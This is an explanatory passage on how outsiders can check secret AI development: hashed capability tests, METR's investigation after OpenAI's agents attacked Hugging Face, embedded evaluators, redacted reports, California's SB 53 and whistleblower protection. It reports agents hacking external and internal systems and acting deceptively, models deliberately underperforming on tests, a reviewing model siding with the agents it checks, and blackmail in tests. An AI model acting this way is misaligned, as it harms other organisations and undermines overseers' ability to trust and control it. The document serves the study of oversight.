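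Each expert writes questions, combines every answer with its question, hashes the result, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer the ones they can and hash their answers. The auditor then drops any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes differ, and publishes the rest. The auditor never sees an answer. A developer can put the published questions to its model, hash the model's answers and count the matches. Even a secret project could do this, because nobody outside needs access to the model.

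The answers have to match exactly, since changing one letter produces a completely different hash. This limits the test to questions with a single standard answer, such as the name of a chemical.

The main weakness is that anyone can hash a list of possible answers and look for a match. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses. Experts can slow guessing by choosing a hash function that requires more computation. In one suggested setting, each guess takes a processor core about a minute. The hash also includes the question, so an attacker must start again for each one. Even so, trying 10,000 chemicals would take one core about 167 hours and cost roughly $8 at five cents an hour. Trying ten billion possibilities would cost about $8 million, but a language model could rank the most likely answers first. If the right one were among its top 100, the attacker would find it in under two hours.

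The developer can also lie about the score, or the model can do badly on purpose. Cryptographic proofs might one day show that a developer really ran a particular model on the test, but they wouldn't show whether the model did badly on purpose. For now, the method mainly helps honest developers who want to know what their models can do, and anyone who doubts a developer's honesty needs to have someone present when the test is run.

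### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outside investigators onto its premises after its agents attacked Hugging Face. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent two days there at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had set up. The investigators also talked in some depth with nine researchers.

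OpenAI had selected the data, so the investigators needed to know whether anything was missing. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted in their draft that the data had gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. They then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had allowed only one visit, the investigators would have had to rely on the narrower selection.

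The agreed scope was much narrower than the investigators' access. It covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why, including one that OpenAI had requested on whether the security test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, how training had produced the behaviour, or the planned repairs. The period they covered ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date.

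They also couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model, and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report.

Anyone who fears leaks has an obvious reason to keep the training details secret. But a verdict on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate would probably have told rivals little, and it is what a sceptical outsider would most want to know.

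Even with better access, the investigators would have had too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 65 working years to finish them. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

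METR took no payment, but it wanted companies to keep inviting investigators in. It acknowledged that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not depend on being invited back.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September pledge was meant to make outside access permanent. Under the terms quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a team of outsiders would get continuing, "employee-like access" to verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process.

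A month later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive such access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what they hide.

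Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from outside evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when an assessment really needs them. METR researchers on other projects, including other projects with Anthropic, can't see the evaluation team's work.

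These terms do much to address both fears, because the evaluators can learn what a model does without learning everything about how to build it. But they apply only to METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo's team is the closest to being embedded. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in one large training run.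 According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce has about six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi points out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Amodei's description listed that job first. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team but is not on an approved list. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms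 it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Gyges argued in September, before either company published its terms, that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it had too few staff, it had close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it granted. Anthropic's promise not to veto findings answers part of this objection, since a critical report can now appear even if the company objects. The rest of the objection stands. Anthropic can choose its embedded evaluators and send them away, which a large bank can't do with the examiners regulators place inside it, though Anthropic compares the two.

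Embedding evaluators is also riskier for a small team than for a large company. If each person independently has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, as Conjecture's arithmetic assumes, a team of 20 has about an 18% chance of a leak, and adding six evaluators raises it to about 23%. Attackers can also target the evaluators' employer. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A small team could reduce these risks by admitting only one or two evaluators and keeping all their work on its own machines.

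### What the public version leaves out

Most people will only see a published report with details removed. Readers can judge its argument, but they need someone who has seen both the full and published versions to tell them whether the missing details would change their minds.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's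 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The published sentence wasn't false, and 1.97 is hardly different from 2, but someone who read only the public version could have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR corrected that impression without publishing the details that Anthropic thought would help rivals. A trusted reader can therefore make a redacted report more informative, but the public still has to trust that reader, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most useful.

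METR had tested this arrangement on a smaller scale. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February report, METR used a version with five passages missing from the public one, along with Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended outside review to internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the four companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier work of this kind.

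Publishing the results of an outside check on a secret project can itself give rivals information. The Indian Express reported that METR's November assessment revealed three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training runs had finished in July, between August and September, and between September and October. Rivals learned how often Anthropic was producing new models, but not how it made them. The reasoning in the formal race models implies that this news could calm a distant rival or alarm a close one.

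### Safety findings that nobody publishes

Outside evaluators look for dangers in a company's models, but the company may know how to prevent a danger and keep that to itself. Some safety researchers worry that laboratories withhold such findings for commercial reasons. A company might want to advertise its models as safer than a competitor's, or avoid bad press for admitting that its models behaved badly. News coverage was hostile when Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, and a competitor might conclude that it is better not to publish such tests.

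The evidence is thin and mostly anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said papers about a problem were much harder to publish if they didn't also offer a solution. But a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than humans, said the team had mostly been free to publish. Two senior Anthropic researchers gave similar accounts of their company, and said people often weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'.

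Lack of time probably explains most of the unpublished work, since writing a paper takes weeks and many results are minor. The evidence of hoarding is better for makers of self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied why these companies were reluctant to share crash data and found that they treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Safety helps them sell because they must convince regulators and passengers that their cars are safe. AI companies may also hoard safety knowledge if customers start choosing models for their safety.

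When a laboratory withholds a finding, for whatever reason, others may waste time rediscovering it or build a stronger model without a protection that already exists. One proposal is for laboratories to share such findings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, or through a trusted intermediary who could remove details that would also speed up capabilities. This suits findings that help with both safety and capabilities, such as ways of supervising a model on tasks too hard for people to judge. The Forum has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among leading companies, but its full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what members must share or whether they do. Academic researchers and small private teams also wouldn't receive the findings unless somebody chose to include them.

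### What the law requires

Governments can demand information that companies would rather withhold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. A "large frontier developer" must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

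OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it is the company's framework under the Californian act and that it covers loss of control among other risks. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

Like the voluntary arrangements, the act combines a public argument with a confidential supplement. But the developer writes the confidential summary itself, and the state has no evaluators on site to check it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and the act gives officials no power to halt a model's training or use.

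The law also largely exempts the kind of team that most worries critics of secrecy. A company is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large one only if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because investors' money isn't revenue, a company like Safe Superintelligence Inc. could raise billions of dollars, sell nothing, and not have to provide the state with a framework or summaries of internal use. If it passed the computing threshold, it would still have to report certain serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody was in imminent danger.

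A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, a team could spend nearly $140 million on a training run and stay below the threshold. If it had a secret method that made training ten times as efficient, it could build a model that would otherwise have cost $1.4 billion. Success in private capabilities research would therefore make the team less likely to come under the act. Kokotajlo's proposed trigger, a score on agreed benchmarks, would apply to such a team if it reported its scores honestly.

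New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is modelled closely on the Californian act and has the same revenue threshold, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a lower computing threshold, normally 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model and generally have to use independent outside evaluators. But signing is voluntary, and the EU's AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market. The act exempts research before a model reaches the market, and a model that a company uses only for internal processes will often not count as being on the market.

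The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is not legally binding. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So the accord may have encouraged some real access. But OpenAI's limited programme plausibly satisfies it, as thezvi notes, and Safe Superintelligence Inc. didn't sign it.

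Courts may be more intrusive. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand documents and sworn testimony, which METR's investigators couldn't do. But the state is acting after the harm was done, and it knew where to look partly because the agents had attacked another company.

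### Whistleblowers

An employee can warn outsiders about a project that no evaluator or official knows exists. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing some staff who report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It covers staff responsible for managing serious risks, who must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who notices a problem outside their own job may not qualify for this protection, although older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

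A protected channel to officials is less likely to leak secrets than a story in the press, because employees can describe the danger without publishing the method. But it works only if employees trust it. Vox reported in 2024 that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

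How companies treat staff who cooperate with evaluators can also make outside checks harder. thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders can't tell whether the firings were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them employee-like access. He says nobody had a good answer. Even if OpenAI was right to fire the researchers, other employees may now say less to the assessors it has invited in.

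A whistleblower in a small secret team would be easier to identify. If only three of its 20 members know about a dangerous result, an anonymous report leaves three suspects. The team's internal secrecy may also keep the other 17 from learning there is anything to report.
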